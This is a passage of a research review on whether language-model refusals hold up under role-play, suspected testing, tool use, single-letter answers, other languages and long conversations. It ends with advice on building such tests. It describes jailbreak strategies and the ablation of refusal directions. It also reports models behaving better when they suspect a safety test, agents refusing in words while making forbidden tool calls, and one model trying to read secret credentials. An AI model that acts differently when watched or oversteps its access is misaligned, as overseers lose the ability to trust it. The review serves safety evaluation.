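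### How much of the effect comes from the character?

Chowdhury and colleagues also tested every combination of three components of their role-play prompts: the description of the character, the scenario, and the closing instructions about the task and answer. They kept the system prompt the same throughout, which removes the problem with the main comparison. The table shows how much each addition raised harmful compliance, averaged over the four models, both benchmarks and all four prompts.

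| Component added | Already in the prompt | Rise in harmful compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Scenario | Instructions | 38.4 points |
| Instructions | Scenario | 53.7 points |
| Character | Scenario and instructions | 12.4 points |

Adding the character raised compliance the least, which seems to count against the first explanation. But it was added last, when compliance had already risen and had less room to increase. The settings were also professional, such as historical analysis and a security exercise. A model playing an analyst may hardly move along the Assistant Axis, since Lu and colleagues found that analysts are near the assistant end.

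The two studies may therefore describe different ways of producing the same result. A sinister character can make a model stop behaving like the assistant, while a professional scenario can make compliance look like part of the assistant's job. Measuring where the models fall on the axis when given Chowdhury and colleagues' prompts would help test this.

The professional scenarios come closest to the third explanation, because analysts and security teams sometimes have good reasons to discuss harmful methods. But the researchers counted harmful compliance separately from other non-refusals, and harmful compliance rose steeply. A legitimate setting doesn't make an answer safe if the answer contains the same harmful help as before.

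Neither study tested a plain request for a story, or a hypothetical case with no character and no special instructions. Jamil and Schmitt's users made their cases hypothetical, but only after an earlier request. These experiments therefore can't show whether stories and hypothetical cases weaken refusals as much as assigned characters do.

### When the model suspects a test

A model that believes a scenario is artificial might comply more readily with a harmful request because nothing real seems to be at stake, or it might refuse because somebody may be testing whether it will comply. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* raises the first possibility.

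Zhuang and Aranguri (2026), in *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal*, found more evidence of the second. They ran each of 55 harmful prompts through Qwen3-32B 500 times and had a judge model check whether its written reasoning mentioned being tested. They also separated thoughts about a test of ability, such as following complicated instructions, from thoughts about a test of safety, such as whether the model would refuse.

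| What the reasoning mentions | Share of answers | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|
| No test | 65.1% | 34.7% |
| A test of ability | 10.4% | 42.6% |
| A test of safety | 10.9% | 79.8% |
| A test of both | 7.2% | 54.1% |
| A test, but not of what | 4.0% | 77.2% |

The model refused more than twice as often when it mentioned a safety test as when it mentioned no test. Some of this gap arises because certain prompts lead to both more refusals and more mentions of testing. When every prompt is weighted equally, the model still refused 73.6% of the time when it mentioned a safety test, compared with 38.8% when it mentioned no test.

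The model refused 44.7% of the time overall, about ten points more than when it didn't mention a test. If suspecting a test caused the whole difference, the overall rate would overstate by that much how often the model refuses these prompts when it doesn't suspect one. The effect would probably be smaller on an ordinary benchmark, because the researchers chose these 55 prompts for provoking the most thoughts about testing.

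However, the suspicion of a test may not be the cause. A blatantly harmful request looks like both a test and something to refuse, so the model may already be likely to refuse when it mentions the test. Zhuang and Aranguri tried to separate these explanations by inserting sentences about testing into the model's reasoning. Their paper gives conflicting accounts of which kind of sentence raised compliance, so the experiment doesn't resolve the question. The main results also come from one model, which may be unusually sensitive to thoughts about tests.

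*Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* describes less direct evidence for the same conclusion, from an experiment in Anthropic's report on Claude Sonnet 4.5. When researchers suppressed internal features associated with fake or suspicious content, the model less often mentioned being tested and misbehaved more. This fits the idea that the model behaves better when it suspects a test, although misbehaviour covers much more than failing to refuse.

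A model may also recognise a test without mentioning it. In *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Montoya, Haskins and Adams trained models to write code in a slightly different style when a task looked like a test. They then replaced the parts of the reasoning that mentioned testing until no mention remained. The difference in style persisted, at 7.0 points in one model and 65.3 in a smaller one. The model may therefore have recognised a test in some of the answers that Zhuang and Aranguri classed as not mentioning one.

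A more direct experiment would send the same harmful request in two versions, one with evidence that the scenario is simulated and the other with equally strong evidence that it is real, without mentioning refusal in either. It would also need to separate a simulation from a safety test, because a simulation suggests that the answer has no consequences, while a test suggests that someone will judge it. None of these studies makes that comparison, so the evidence that models refuse more when they suspect a safety test can't show what they would do if they only believed the scenario was unreal.

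## Do refusals in chat carry over to tool use and other answer formats?

Models refuse less often when they act through software tools or answer multiple-choice questions than when they reply in ordinary text, even when they can still tell that a request is harmful. A model that acts through tools, called an agent, can respond to a request by sending an email or searching a database. It does this by writing a tool call, a short structured command that other software carries out. In a multiple-choice test, the whole answer may be a single letter.

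### From plain chat to a tool call

Llama-3.1-8B's fall from 94% refusals in chat to 10% with tools comes from an experiment in which Rodríguez and colleagues changed the setting step by step. They gave eight open models harmful requests from AgentHarm, a benchmark whose tasks come with the tools needed to carry them out. There were five conditions:

- Plain chat: the model has no tools and answers in prose.
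- Agent prompt: the system prompt describes an autonomous assistant that acts through tools, but provides none.
- Tools visible, neutral prompt: the model sees the relevant tools, but the user asks for an answer in prose.
- Tools visible, agent prompt: the same, except that the system prompt urges the model to use the tools.
- Tool call requested: the user also tells the model to carry out the request with the tools.

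The table gives refusal rates, averaged over three wordings of each instruction.

| Model | Plain chat | Agent prompt | Tools visible, neutral prompt | Tools visible, agent prompt | Tool call requested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 94.1% | 96.3% | 55.1% | 39.5% | 9.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 96.8% | 96.9% | 81.1% | 73.0% | 29.5% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 72.5% | 80.6% | 64.2% | 53.5% | 45.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 97.1% | 99.0% | 78.7% | 74.4% | 53.7% |
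| Llama-3.1-70B | 89.2% | 97.4% | 71.5% | 64.2% | 60.7% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 94.5% | 92.1% | 85.7% | 79.1% | 67.3% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 93.5% | 94.0% | 87.1% | 85.0% | 78.0% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.8% | 98.1% | 88.9% | 82.6% | 79.4% |

The agent prompt alone had little effect, and refusals rose slightly in six of the eight models. Showing the tools to the models lowered refusals in all eight, even though the user had asked for prose. With the agent prompt in place, showing the tools accounted for 35% to 88% of the total drop.

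The researchers also counted refusals differently across the five conditions. In the first two, a judge model read the answers. In the other three, the researchers checked whether the tested model had called a tool belonging to the harmful task. A model that wrote out harmful advice without calling a tool therefore didn't count as complying, so the models may have refused even less often in the middle conditions than the table suggests.

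The refusal rates for plain chat may be too high, because AgentHarm asks for actions that a model without tools can't take. Rodríguez and colleagues did not count answers that only mentioned missing tools as refusals, but by the same definition the models still refused 23 to 61% of harmless AgentHarm requests in plain chat. Some refusals of the harmful requests therefore probably had little to do with harm. Llama-3.1-8B refused about 32% of the harmless requests, which could explain only part of its 84-point drop.

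In a rougher check, the models worked through each task over several turns. For seven of the models, the share of runs that ended in a refusal was within about 7 percentage points of the single-turn refusal rate. The exception was Llama-3.1-8B, with 31.6% of multi-turn runs ending in a refusal, compared with a single-turn rate of 7.5%. But a run that ends in a refusal may still contain harmful tool calls, so the higher rate doesn't necessarily mean less harm.

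The drop also varied with the kind of request. When asked to send someone's private information to an unauthorised person, Llama-3.1-8B refused 99.6% of the time in chat and 0.4% with tools. For gpt-oss-20b the rates were 34.0% and 29.6%, a difference that could be due to chance.

### Refusing in words while acting

A model with tools can refuse a request and still act on it in the same run. *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) scored tool calls and final messages separately for six commercial and open models in fields such as finance and pharmaceuticals. When the system prompt encouraged tool use, GPT-5.2 had already attempted a forbidden call in 211 of the 266 runs (79%) that it ended with a refusal. The share for Claude Sonnet 4.5 was 7%.

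Not all of these runs are contradictions. A model might open a file, find private data in it and then decline to pass the data on. Cartagena and Teixeira counted opening the file as forbidden because the tool's description labelled the data as sensitive. They acknowledge that one can't always tell from the order of events what the model was trying to do.

Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, measured how often a chat refusal fails to carry over. If $R$ is the set of harmful requests that a model refuses in chat, their measure is

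$$\Delta=\frac{|\{t\in R:\ \text{the model makes an unsafe tool call for } t\}|}{|R|}$$

This rate, like Jamil and Schmitt's collapse rate, covers only cases where the model refused at first. Across five open models, it ranged from 10% for Command R 7B to 52% for Qwen3-14B, although the two had refused similar shares of the requests in chat (67% and 75%).

Command R's figure is low partly because it seldom uses tools. It made a call for only 11% of harmful requests, and all of those calls were unsafe. Claude Sonnet 4.5 looks good in Cartagena and Teixeira's results for a similar reason. With a neutral system prompt, it avoided forbidden calls in 80% of runs, compared with 21 to 33% for the other five models, but it called no tool in 74% of runs. In runs where they did call a tool, all six models avoided forbidden calls only 11 to 24% of the time.

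Adding safety instructions to the system prompt helped in both studies. GPT-5.2 avoided forbidden calls in 73% of runs with the instructions, up from 31% without them. Gupta and colleagues' measure, where lower is better, fell from 25% to 3% for Gemma 3 27B but only from 63% to 39% for Qwen3-14B.

Tools can weaken refusals even when the model gives its harmful answer in text. Takehi, Hachiuma and colleagues (2026), in *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically*, gave 11 models harmful requests about images, with and without tools for examining the image, such as zooming and reading text. With tools, the share of requests the models failed to refuse rose by 2.3 to 12.6 percentage points. It rose from 14.6% to 16.8% for GPT-5.4 and from 20.8% to 25.5% for Claude Opus 4.7.

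These changes are much smaller than most of those in AgentHarm, perhaps because the tools only helped the model look at something. The models also differ, so the comparison is rough. The tools' output hardly mattered. The failure rate was 34.0% with a working zoom tool and 34.2% with a fake one that returned the original image.

Takehi and colleagues suggest that tool results bury the original request, and they found more failures to refuse in runs with more tool calls. But refusing could itself reduce the number of calls, since a model that is going to refuse doesn't need to keep examining the image. More convincing evidence is that repeating the request and the image just before the final answer reduced failures in every model they tested.

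### Recognising harm and acting on it

When a model carries out a request it would refuse in chat, it may not have detected the harm, or it may have detected it and complied anyway. To tell which, Rodríguez and colleagues computed a harm direction from the model's activations on harmful and harmless requests, much as Ball and colleagues did in their jailbreak study. A request's harm score is the position of the model's activations along that direction just before it answers.

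The direction found in chat still separated harmful requests from harmless ones when the models had tools. In a random pair of one harmful and one harmless request, the harmful one scored higher 76 to 91% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 50% by chance. The figure was 81% for Llama-3.1-8B, even though that model refused fewer than one in ten of the harmful requests.

But the same score was less likely to lead to a refusal. Let $P_c(s)$ be the chance that a model refuses a request with score $s$ in setting $c$, either chat or tool use. The threshold $\tau_c$ is the score at which that chance is one half:

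$$P_c(\tau_c)=\tfrac12$$

The harm threshold for refusal was higher with tools than in chat. For example, if a set of harmful requests had scores from 2 to 10, and the threshold was 1 in chat and 6 with tools, the model would refuse nearly all of them in chat but mostly just those above 6 with tools. The measured refusal rates fit this pattern. They differed between the two settings by 43 to 98 percentage points among the third of requests with the lowest harm scores, and by less among the requests with the highest scores.

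This comparison assumes that a given score means the same thing in both settings, which is only roughly true. The harm directions from chat and tool use had a cosine similarity of 0.22 to 0.71, while two estimates from the same setting had a similarity of at least 0.94. The evidence that harm remains detectable is therefore stronger than the evidence for the exact thresholds.

Gupta and colleagues tested whether a weakened refusal signal causes the unsafe tool calls. With tools, activations along their refusal direction fell in four of five models. Resetting those activations to their level in chat eliminated 90% of unsafe calls in Gemma, but only 13 to 34% in the other four models. Most of the improvement came from models calling no tool at all rather than making a safer call.

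This suggests that a weaker signal is only part of the cause, but the test has a serious flaw. Removing the direction should reduce refusals, yet it increased them in Qwen and Gemma, so the researchers may not have found the direction that controls refusal in those models. Only Command R's direction passed Arditi and colleagues' check for side effects on harmless prompts. Even there, restoring the signal undid just 34% of the unsafe calls.

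Other experiments separate recognising harm from refusing. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, deleted the refusal direction from OLMo-3, an open model. The model's refusal rate on the test prompts dropped from 25% to zero, while its moral judgements hardly changed. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) studied a multilingual model and found the clearest harm signal in the middle layers. The change that accompanied refusal was largest in late layers and nearly at right angles to the harm direction, with a cosine similarity of at most 0.10.

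Rodríguez and colleagues, by contrast, found that the harm and refusal directions were closely aligned. They measured both just before the answer, which may explain the disagreement. *HARC* (2026) describes earlier work that takes the harm direction from the request and the refusal direction from the tokens after it. By the time the model starts to answer, its recognition of harm and its tendency to refuse may be hard to tell apart. *HARC* also found that the two directions diverge most in the late layers of Llama-3.1-8B.

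In Chowdhury and colleagues' role-play prompts, the distinction between harmful and harmless requests had mostly faded by that point, whereas with tools it could still be detected. Although the studies measured the distinction differently, role-play and tools may disrupt different parts of the path from recognising a harmful request to refusing it.

### Answering with a single letter

Formats other than tool use also lower refusals. Some older models, for instance, refused less often when users phrased harmful requests in the past tense. Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026) studied multiple-choice questions in *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, using WMDP, a benchmark of 3,668 questions about dangerous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. They removed the answer options to make open questions, then asked Llama-3.1-8B each one ten times and Qwen3-8B eight times.

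About 10% of Llama's answers to the open questions were refusals, and about 1% of Qwen's. Even when Llama had refused a question in most of its ten attempts, it almost always picked a letter in the multiple-choice version. It was correct about as often as on questions it had never refused, so it wasn't simply guessing.

The researchers then tested which part of the multiple-choice prompt affected refusals, using questions that Llama usually refused when they were open-ended. With only the question and its options, the probability that the answer would begin like a refusal was about 50%. When the prompt said that exactly one option was correct, the probability was between 34% and 52%. Telling the model to reply with only a letter cut it to about 5%. The letter instruction had the same effect on Qwen.

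A multiple-choice score measures what the model knows, but it is almost no evidence of whether the model would refuse to explain that knowledge. Answering with a single letter is arguably defensible, because the four options are already in the prompt and the letter gives the user at most $\log_2 4=2$ bits of information, far less than a written explanation.

Llama's internal representations of the questions it usually refused in open form had a cosine similarity of about 0.11 with the refusal direction. The same questions in multiple-choice form scored about 0.035, close to the 0.03 of harmless prompts. Epifantsev and colleagues correctly report a threefold difference between the two forms, but both values are small (angles of about 84 and 88 degrees) compared with the 0.34 for a set of plainly harmful prompts.

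They also disabled ten of the attention heads that contribute most to the answer letter. (Attention heads are the parts of a model that move information between tokens.) The probability of the correct letter fell from 0.77 to about 0.65, and the probability of starting with "I", as nearly all of Llama's refusals do, rose from under 0.01 to about 0.05. Disabling random heads in the same layers had almost no effect. So choosing a letter does seem to compete with refusing, but these heads can't fully explain why refusals were rare, because the model still rarely refused without them.

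The evidence from Qwen for the competing-heads explanation was weaker. Its similarities to the refusal direction were close to zero in both formats, there were only 67 refused questions to compare, and disabling the heads did not bring refusals back. The explanation is therefore supported by only one small model, although the effect of the letter instruction appeared in both models.

Instructions to answer with only a letter or to call a tool leave a model no obvious way to refuse. This could explain some of the drop in refusals with tools, but not the part that occurs when the tools are merely visible and the user wants prose. Researchers could test this by adding an answer option or a tool for declining and measuring how many refusals return.

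### Refusal directions across languages

Changing the language leaves more of the refusal mechanism intact. In *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) translated harmful and harmless prompts into 13 languages and extracted a refusal direction from the English versions. Removing that direction sharply raised compliance in all the other languages. Removing directions extracted from German, Chinese or Thai worked about as well, with compliance near or above 90% in most languages.

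This is strong evidence that an intervention generalises, but the trained refusals generalised less well. Before any intervention, Llama-3.1-8B complied with 1.9% of harmful requests in English, 29.2% in Korean and 82.9% in Yoruba. Wang and colleagues found that the refusal directions were nearly parallel across languages, but the activations separated harmful from harmless prompts less clearly outside English. The failure across languages therefore seems to come at an earlier stage than the failure with tools, where the models could still distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones but refused less readily.

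The transfer also has limits. In *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, Ivanova (2026) repeated the experiment on Qwen2.5-14B with Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik. The unmodified model complied with 24.7% of harmful requests in Belarusian, 87.9% in Bashkir and 92.0% in Tajik. Adding the English refusal direction reduced this to 1% in Belarusian, but only to 41% in Bashkir and 43% in Tajik.

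Ivanova also tried directions from each language. A model that already complies with most requests leaves little room for an increase, so the comparison uses the share of the remaining room that removing a direction fills:

$$\Delta=\frac{c_{\text{after}}-c_{\text{before}}}{1-c_{\text{before}}}$$

where $c$ is the compliance rate. The Bashkir and Tajik directions had no useful effect even in their own languages, and Ivanova concludes that they don't reliably control refusal anywhere. For Tajik that is a little too strong. Removing the Tajik direction raised compliance in Belarusian from about 25% to 72%, which by this formula fills 63% of the room.

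The English refusal direction has a weaker effect in Bashkir and Tajik, which fits Tan and colleagues' finding that steering vectors transfer better between settings where the unsteered model behaves similarly. It is also hard to extract a good refusal direction from a language in which the model almost never refuses.

### What a chat test can say about an agent

Chat tests are a poor way to choose between agents. Across Rodríguez and colleagues' eight models, the rank correlation between refusals in plain chat and refusals when the user requests a tool call was only 0.24. Eight models are too few for a precise estimate, but a developer relying on chat results would have missed a large difference between two of them. The refusal rates of Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-4-12B were within one percentage point of each other in chat but 68 points apart with tools.

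Compliance with harmful requests in chat predicts a model's behaviour with tools better than refusal does. Requesting a tool call didn't raise the refusal rate of any of the eight models, and none of Takehi and colleagues' 11 models refused more often on average with tools. A model that complies in chat is therefore unlikely to start refusing once it has tools. It may still do less harm as an agent if it rarely uses them. Command R failed to refuse a third of harmful requests in chat, but made unsafe calls for only 11% of them. Testing harmless tasks as well would show whether a model is being careful or just not using its tools.

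A chat refusal can show that a model recognises a harmful request, and developers can build on that recognition. Safety instructions made agents safer in two of these studies, and Kutasov and colleagues reduced misconduct by adding tools to training prompts. But a chat test can't show how often the model will act on what it recognises, or whether its words will match its tool calls.

These studies also don't give a figure that developers could subtract from a chat score. The largest drops come from open models with at most 70 billion parameters, and Rodríguez and colleagues turned off written reasoning where they could. Reasoning before each action might or might not help an agent notice harm in time. In one of Cartagena and Teixeira's runs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 identified an attempt to manipulate it and decided not to help, but then tried to read four secret credentials, reasoning that the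 system's access controls would stop it if necessary.

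## What do developers measure, and what has happened in long real conversations?

In *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025), OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards can be less reliable in long conversations, and that parts of the model's safety training may degrade as a conversation grows. For example, ChatGPT might correctly point to a crisis hotline when someone first mentions suicide, but after many messages give an answer that its safeguards should have prevented.

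A model's parameters stay the same during a conversation, so its training doesn't literally wear off. But the text the model responds to changes as the user's messages and its own answers accumulate. This accumulation could weaken a safeguard in one way by causing persona drift, which Lu and colleagues saw in therapy-like conversations, but OpenAI did not identify a mechanism.

### The events behind the statement

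OpenAI said it was publishing the post earlier than planned because of recent cases of people using ChatGPT during acute crises, but it named nobody. Edwards (2025), in *After teen suicide, OpenAI claims it is "helping people when they need it most"*, notes that the post followed news of a lawsuit by Matt and Maria Raine, whose 16-year-old son Adam had died by suicide that April after extensive interactions with ChatGPT. The family's claims about ChatGPT's role are allegations, and OpenAI's hotline example is general and does not describe Adam's case.

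The statement is good evidence that safeguards sometimes weaken in real use, because a company has little reason to invent such a problem. But it doesn't include a failure rate or the conversation length at which the risk rises.

OpenAI also uses classifiers to block ChatGPT answers that break its safety rules, but it said they had sometimes underestimated how serious the content was. An unsafe answer reaches the user only if the model writes it and the classifier misses it, and tests of the model alone measure only how often the model writes one.

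### OpenAI's later figures

OpenAI later reported that an updated GPT-5 was over 95% reliable in longer, more challenging conversations, according to the technology news site The Decoder. The share of answers that met OpenAI's standards rose from 77% to 91% on tests about suicide and from 50% to 97% on tests about emotional dependence.

A score of 95% means different things for a user depending on whether it counts answers or whole conversations. If 5% of answers fell short and the failures were independent, 64% of conversations with 20 answers would contain at least one failure (1 − 0.95²⁰). A model that failed in only 5% of whole conversations would be far safer.

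OpenAI has since worked on risks that can't be seen in any single message. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes updates that help ChatGPT notice subtle or changing signs of danger over time. OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, responds more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol when the danger comes from the broader context rather than an explicit request.

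OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), its report on the model's abilities and safety, has separate sections on its tests of static jailbreaks, multi-turn jailbreaks, and mental health conversations with simulated adversarial users. An October update, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), also has sections on multi-turn jailbreaks and mental health. GPT-6.2 followed in November with its own system card.

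OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests for forbidden help in a set of cybersecurity jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This result doesn't show whether refusals about other subjects last through a long conversation.

Some of OpenAI's tests also exaggerate how often models fail in ordinary use. In the GPT-5.2 system card, OpenAI says it built its "Production Benchmarks" around cases its existing models did not yet handle well, and warns that the error rates don't represent average traffic.

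Choosing test cases this way can also make a new model look better than it is. Suppose an old model and a new one each fail on 5% of all prompts, but on different ones. On a test built only from the old model's failures, the old model would fail every time and the new one hardly ever, although neither is safer overall.

### Replaying an older model's conversations

Anthropic tests whether a model can recover after a conversation has gone wrong. Users anonymously shared real conversations about suicide, self-harm and other mental health struggles through a feedback button, and Anthropic has a newer Claude model continue them from the middle. Older Claude models wrote the earlier answers and sometimes handled the conversation badly, but the newer model reads those answers as its own.

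The table compares this replay with two other tests on suicide and self-harm, one with a single message that clearly involves risk and one with a test conversation of several turns. Each figure is the share of responses that were appropriate when the model had no system prompt.

| Model | Single message | Multi-turn test | Replay of real conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.6% | 86% | 91% |
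| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98.7% | 78% | 73% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 97.2% | 56% | 36% |

The three models differ by at most 1.5 points on single messages but by up to 55 points in replay. A developer who tested only on single messages would have missed almost all of the improvement from Opus 4.1 to Opus 4.5, as well as how badly Opus 4.1 recovered.

Replay separates recovering from a mistake from avoiding it in the first place. If a model goes wrong in a share $f$ of conversations and then recovers in a share $r$ of those, the share that goes wrong and stays wrong is

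$$f(1-r)$$

If $f$ is 10%, a recovery rate of 36% would leave 6.4% of all conversations wrong, and a rate of 91% would leave 0.9%. When a model rarely goes wrong, a researcher would need thousands of fresh conversations to collect enough mistakes to estimate $r$ well, whereas replayed conversations start with a mistake already in them.

It also gives every model the same history, much as Yang and colleagues did with fabricated refusals and acceptances, but uses messages from real people. However, a model may recover more or less easily from an older model's mistakes than from its own. Anthropic stresses that replay results don't estimate how often Claude handles new conversations well.

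The comparison between models has other weaknesses. If some of the conversations came from Opus 4.1, they might over-represent its weak points and make it look worse. People who press a feedback button may not be typical users. A recorded user can't react to the new answer, so replay doesn't show whether a correction would last beyond the user's next message.

Opus 4.5 did better on the replay test than on the multi-turn test, although Anthropic calls replay the harder one. The two tests use different conversations and may measure different things. In the multi-turn test, a response could be inappropriate without being dangerous, for example if the model failed to ask a clarifying question or pushed resources on the user too insistently.

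### Recovering from flattery

Anthropic used the same method to test sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear. Opus 4.5, the best model on the suicide replay, did worst on this test. It corrected course in 10% of conversations, compared with 16.5% for Sonnet 4.5 and 37% for Haiku 4.5.

The models had done much better in fresh conversations. When another Claude model played the user over dozens of exchanges, all three scored 70 to 85% lower than Opus 4.1 for sycophancy and for encouraging delusions. So a model can be much less likely to start flattering a user and still usually continue once the conversation contains flattery.

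The low rates may overstate the problem. Anthropic didn't select these conversations for bad answers, so some may have needed little correction. Anthropic attributes the differences to a trade-off with warmth. It had trained Haiku 4.5 to push back more, which testers sometimes found excessive, and had reduced that tendency in Opus 4.5.

Whether a model recovers depends on the subject of the conversation. A model that breaks off a dangerous conversation about self-harm may still continue one in which it has been praising a bad plan.

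### Simulated users in Anthropic's system cards

For its system cards, Anthropic tests models in conversations with simulated users. Its policy experts describe a user's persona, aims and tactics, and a Claude model writes the user's messages from that description. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 counts a conversation as appropriate only if the model behaved well throughout. Anthropic tested the model on its own, as outside developers can use it, and with the system prompt from claude.ai, its consumer service. Neither setup included the extra monitoring Anthropic uses in production.

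These results are from September 2026. Anthropic replaced the model in November, as it announced in *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026).

| Fable 5.1, subject and test | No system prompt | With the claude.ai prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Suicide and self-harm, single message | 99.3% | 100% |
| Suicide and self-harm, conversation | 60% | 94% |
| Child safety, single message | 99.9% | 99.98% |
| Child safety, conversation | 84% | 100% |

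The 99.3% and 60% figures measure different things. A single answer passes if it is harmless, while a conversation passes only if the model responds appropriately from start to finish, which gives it more chances to fail. Fable 5.1 therefore didn't necessarily give dangerous answers in the 40% of conversations that failed.

The system prompt made more difference than the choice of model. It raised Fable 5.1's score on suicide and self-harm conversations by 34 points, whereas the scores of the five recent Claude models that Anthropic compared without a system prompt ranged only from 54% to 69%. In single-message tests, the prompt slightly increased refusals of harmless requests on the subject, from 0% to 0.45%. People who build their own products on the model don't get the prompt's protection unless they write similar instructions.

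Anthropic gives the 60% a margin of error of 14 points either way. For a measured rate $p$ from $n$ independent conversations, the usual 95% margin is about

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

which comes to 14 points with roughly 50 conversations. That is too few to tell whether Fable 5.1 was really better than Claude Mythos 5, which scored 54%.

Anthropic also updates its tests between releases, so even the same model can get different scores in different system cards. A lower score than the 86% Opus 4.5 got in the earlier multi-turn test therefore doesn't show that Claude got worse.

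Experts who read the conversations found weaknesses that the rates don't show. The model sometimes helped before establishing what the user wanted, and sometimes relaxed a limit it had already set. It was also slightly more willing than Mythos 5 to speak as an extremist when the user presented the request as an academic or historical exercise. These problems were not widespread, and the model still declined the most harmful steps. In one influence campaign, it wrote legitimate messages but refused to help disguise coordinated accounts as independent people.

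A refusal can also fail within a single answer. In tests about illegal drugs, Fable 5.1 tended to refuse the explicit request and then give related practical details, presented as harm reduction. Anthropic grades such answers strictly, and many of them discouraged drug use. But a study that checked only for an explicit refusal would have counted them all as safe.

Newer models don't improve evenly across subjects. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, the model did better than Claude Opus 5 in conversations about biological weapons but worse in those about surveillance and influence operations.

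### Cisco's test of 15 closed models

Developers choose their own tests, so outside measurements are a useful check. In *Proprietary Problems* (May 2026), Conley and Chang compared single-turn and multi-turn attacks on 15 closed models. They work for Cisco, which sells AI security products and so benefits if customers believe models need extra protection. Newer models have since replaced the ones they tested.

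Each model received 2,006 single prompts and about 466 multi-turn attacks, in which the attacker could adapt to the model's answers. The table shows how often the attacks succeeded against seven of the models, with two settings of Grok listed separately.

| Model | Single-turn | Multi-turn | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.2% | 11.2% | +9.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7% | 24.7% | +21.9 |
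| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1% | 73.4% | +55.3 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 24.0% | 43.5% | +19.5 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.2% | 88.3% | +54.2 |
| Nova 2 Lite | 34.1% | 7.9% | −26.2 |
| Nova Lite | 63.6% | 28.9% | −34.7 |
| Nova Micro | 64.9% | 30.9% | −34.1 |

Nova 2 Lite, an Amazon model, and Grok without reasoning had almost the same single-turn rate, but their multi-turn rates differed by 80 points, so a customer comparing only single-turn results would have missed this gap.

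Multi-turn attacks on Grok succeeded half as often when its reasoning was turned on. Yang and colleagues also found that written reasoning supported refusals, although they studied a steered model. Users may not know which setting a product uses, so Conley and Chang want developers to publish how such settings affect safety.

The attack success rate fell in conversation for all three Nova models, more likely because the single prompts were harder for them to resist than because conversation itself made them so much safer. Conley and Chang's team had chosen the prompts partly for their high success rates, and many used tricks such as impersonation. The conversations used other strategies, including gradual escalation and role-play. The change in success rate therefore combines the effect of extra turns with the effect of different attacks.

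Role-play was the most successful multi-turn strategy, with a success rate of 29.9% across all models, compared with 20.0% for gradual escalation. Models differed far more, by 80 to 89 percentage points within each strategy. Seven models, including all five Claude models, had multi-turn success rates between 11% and 16%, and most of the differences among them are small enough to be due to chance.

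Conley and Chang tested the models without a product's system prompt or content filters. Anthropic's results with and without its system prompt suggest the rates could be much lower in a finished product, at least for Claude.

Despite Cisco's commercial interest, its figures for Opus 4.5 roughly agree with Anthropic's. Cisco's attacks succeeded 2.2% of the time with single prompts and 11.2% of the time over multiple turns. In Anthropic's tests on suicide and self-harm, the model responded inappropriately to 1.4% of single messages and in 14% of multi-turn scenarios. The tests covered different subjects and applied different standards, so the close match is partly luck, but in both the model failed several times more often in conversations than on single messages.

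## How should a test of generalisation be built?

Conley and Chang used different attacks for single prompts and for conversations, so extra turns may not explain the gap between the two success rates. A better test changes one thing at a time. For an intervention, the steps are:

1. Define refusal, and decide what result would count as generalisation, before looking at any answers.
2. Develop the intervention on the source prompt, then fix it.
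3. Choose held-out requests from several categories of harm.
4. Put every request in every context: cold, after harmless turns, after a refusal, in role-play and with tools.
5. Run the model with and without the intervention in every cell, meaning every combination of a set of requests and a context.
6. Label the answers without knowing which version of the model wrote them.
7. Subtract each cell's own baseline from its result, and calculate a confidence interval.

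A test of a trained refusal needs no intervention and uses the cold requests as its baseline.

### Defining refusal

Different definitions of refusal can give very different refusal rates for the same answers. When Jordan ran 7,664 public test prompts through six models, GPT-5 mini's refusal rate was 32.8% when measured by searching for stock refusal phrases, but 20.9% when measured by two judge models. GPT-5 mini often opens with a refusal phrase and then answers anyway. The phrase search undercounted Claude Opus 5's refusals (7.0% against 11.5%) because that model words them more conversationally. A researcher who picks a definition after seeing the results can easily pick the one that makes the intervention look best.

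A test needs labels for answers that are neither refusals nor compliance. Jordan's judges could also mark an answer as partial or as a clarifying question, and a steering experiment needs a label for incoherent text too. The test should also count blocks by a provider's filter separately from the model's own refusals. On one set of harmless prompts that look harmful, a filter blocked 17.4% of the prompts to Opus 5, while the model itself refused 6.2%. An intervention could change the model's refusal rate without changing the filter's block rate.

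### Choosing the requests

Once the intervention works on the source prompt, researchers should keep all its settings fixed, such as a vector's layer and strength or the number of training steps. If they adjust the strength to improve results on held-out requests, those requests are no longer held out. Any further tuning should use a separate set of prompts. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), for example, trained a refusal vector on half of 402 examples and tested it on the other half.

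The held-out requests should include rewordings of the source prompt, other requests in the same category of harm, and requests in other categories. Ayyub and Strand's vectors removed refusals in only some categories, and a single average across categories would have hidden this. Because wording matters, *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026) tested requests in five forms, including Chinese and mixed-language versions.

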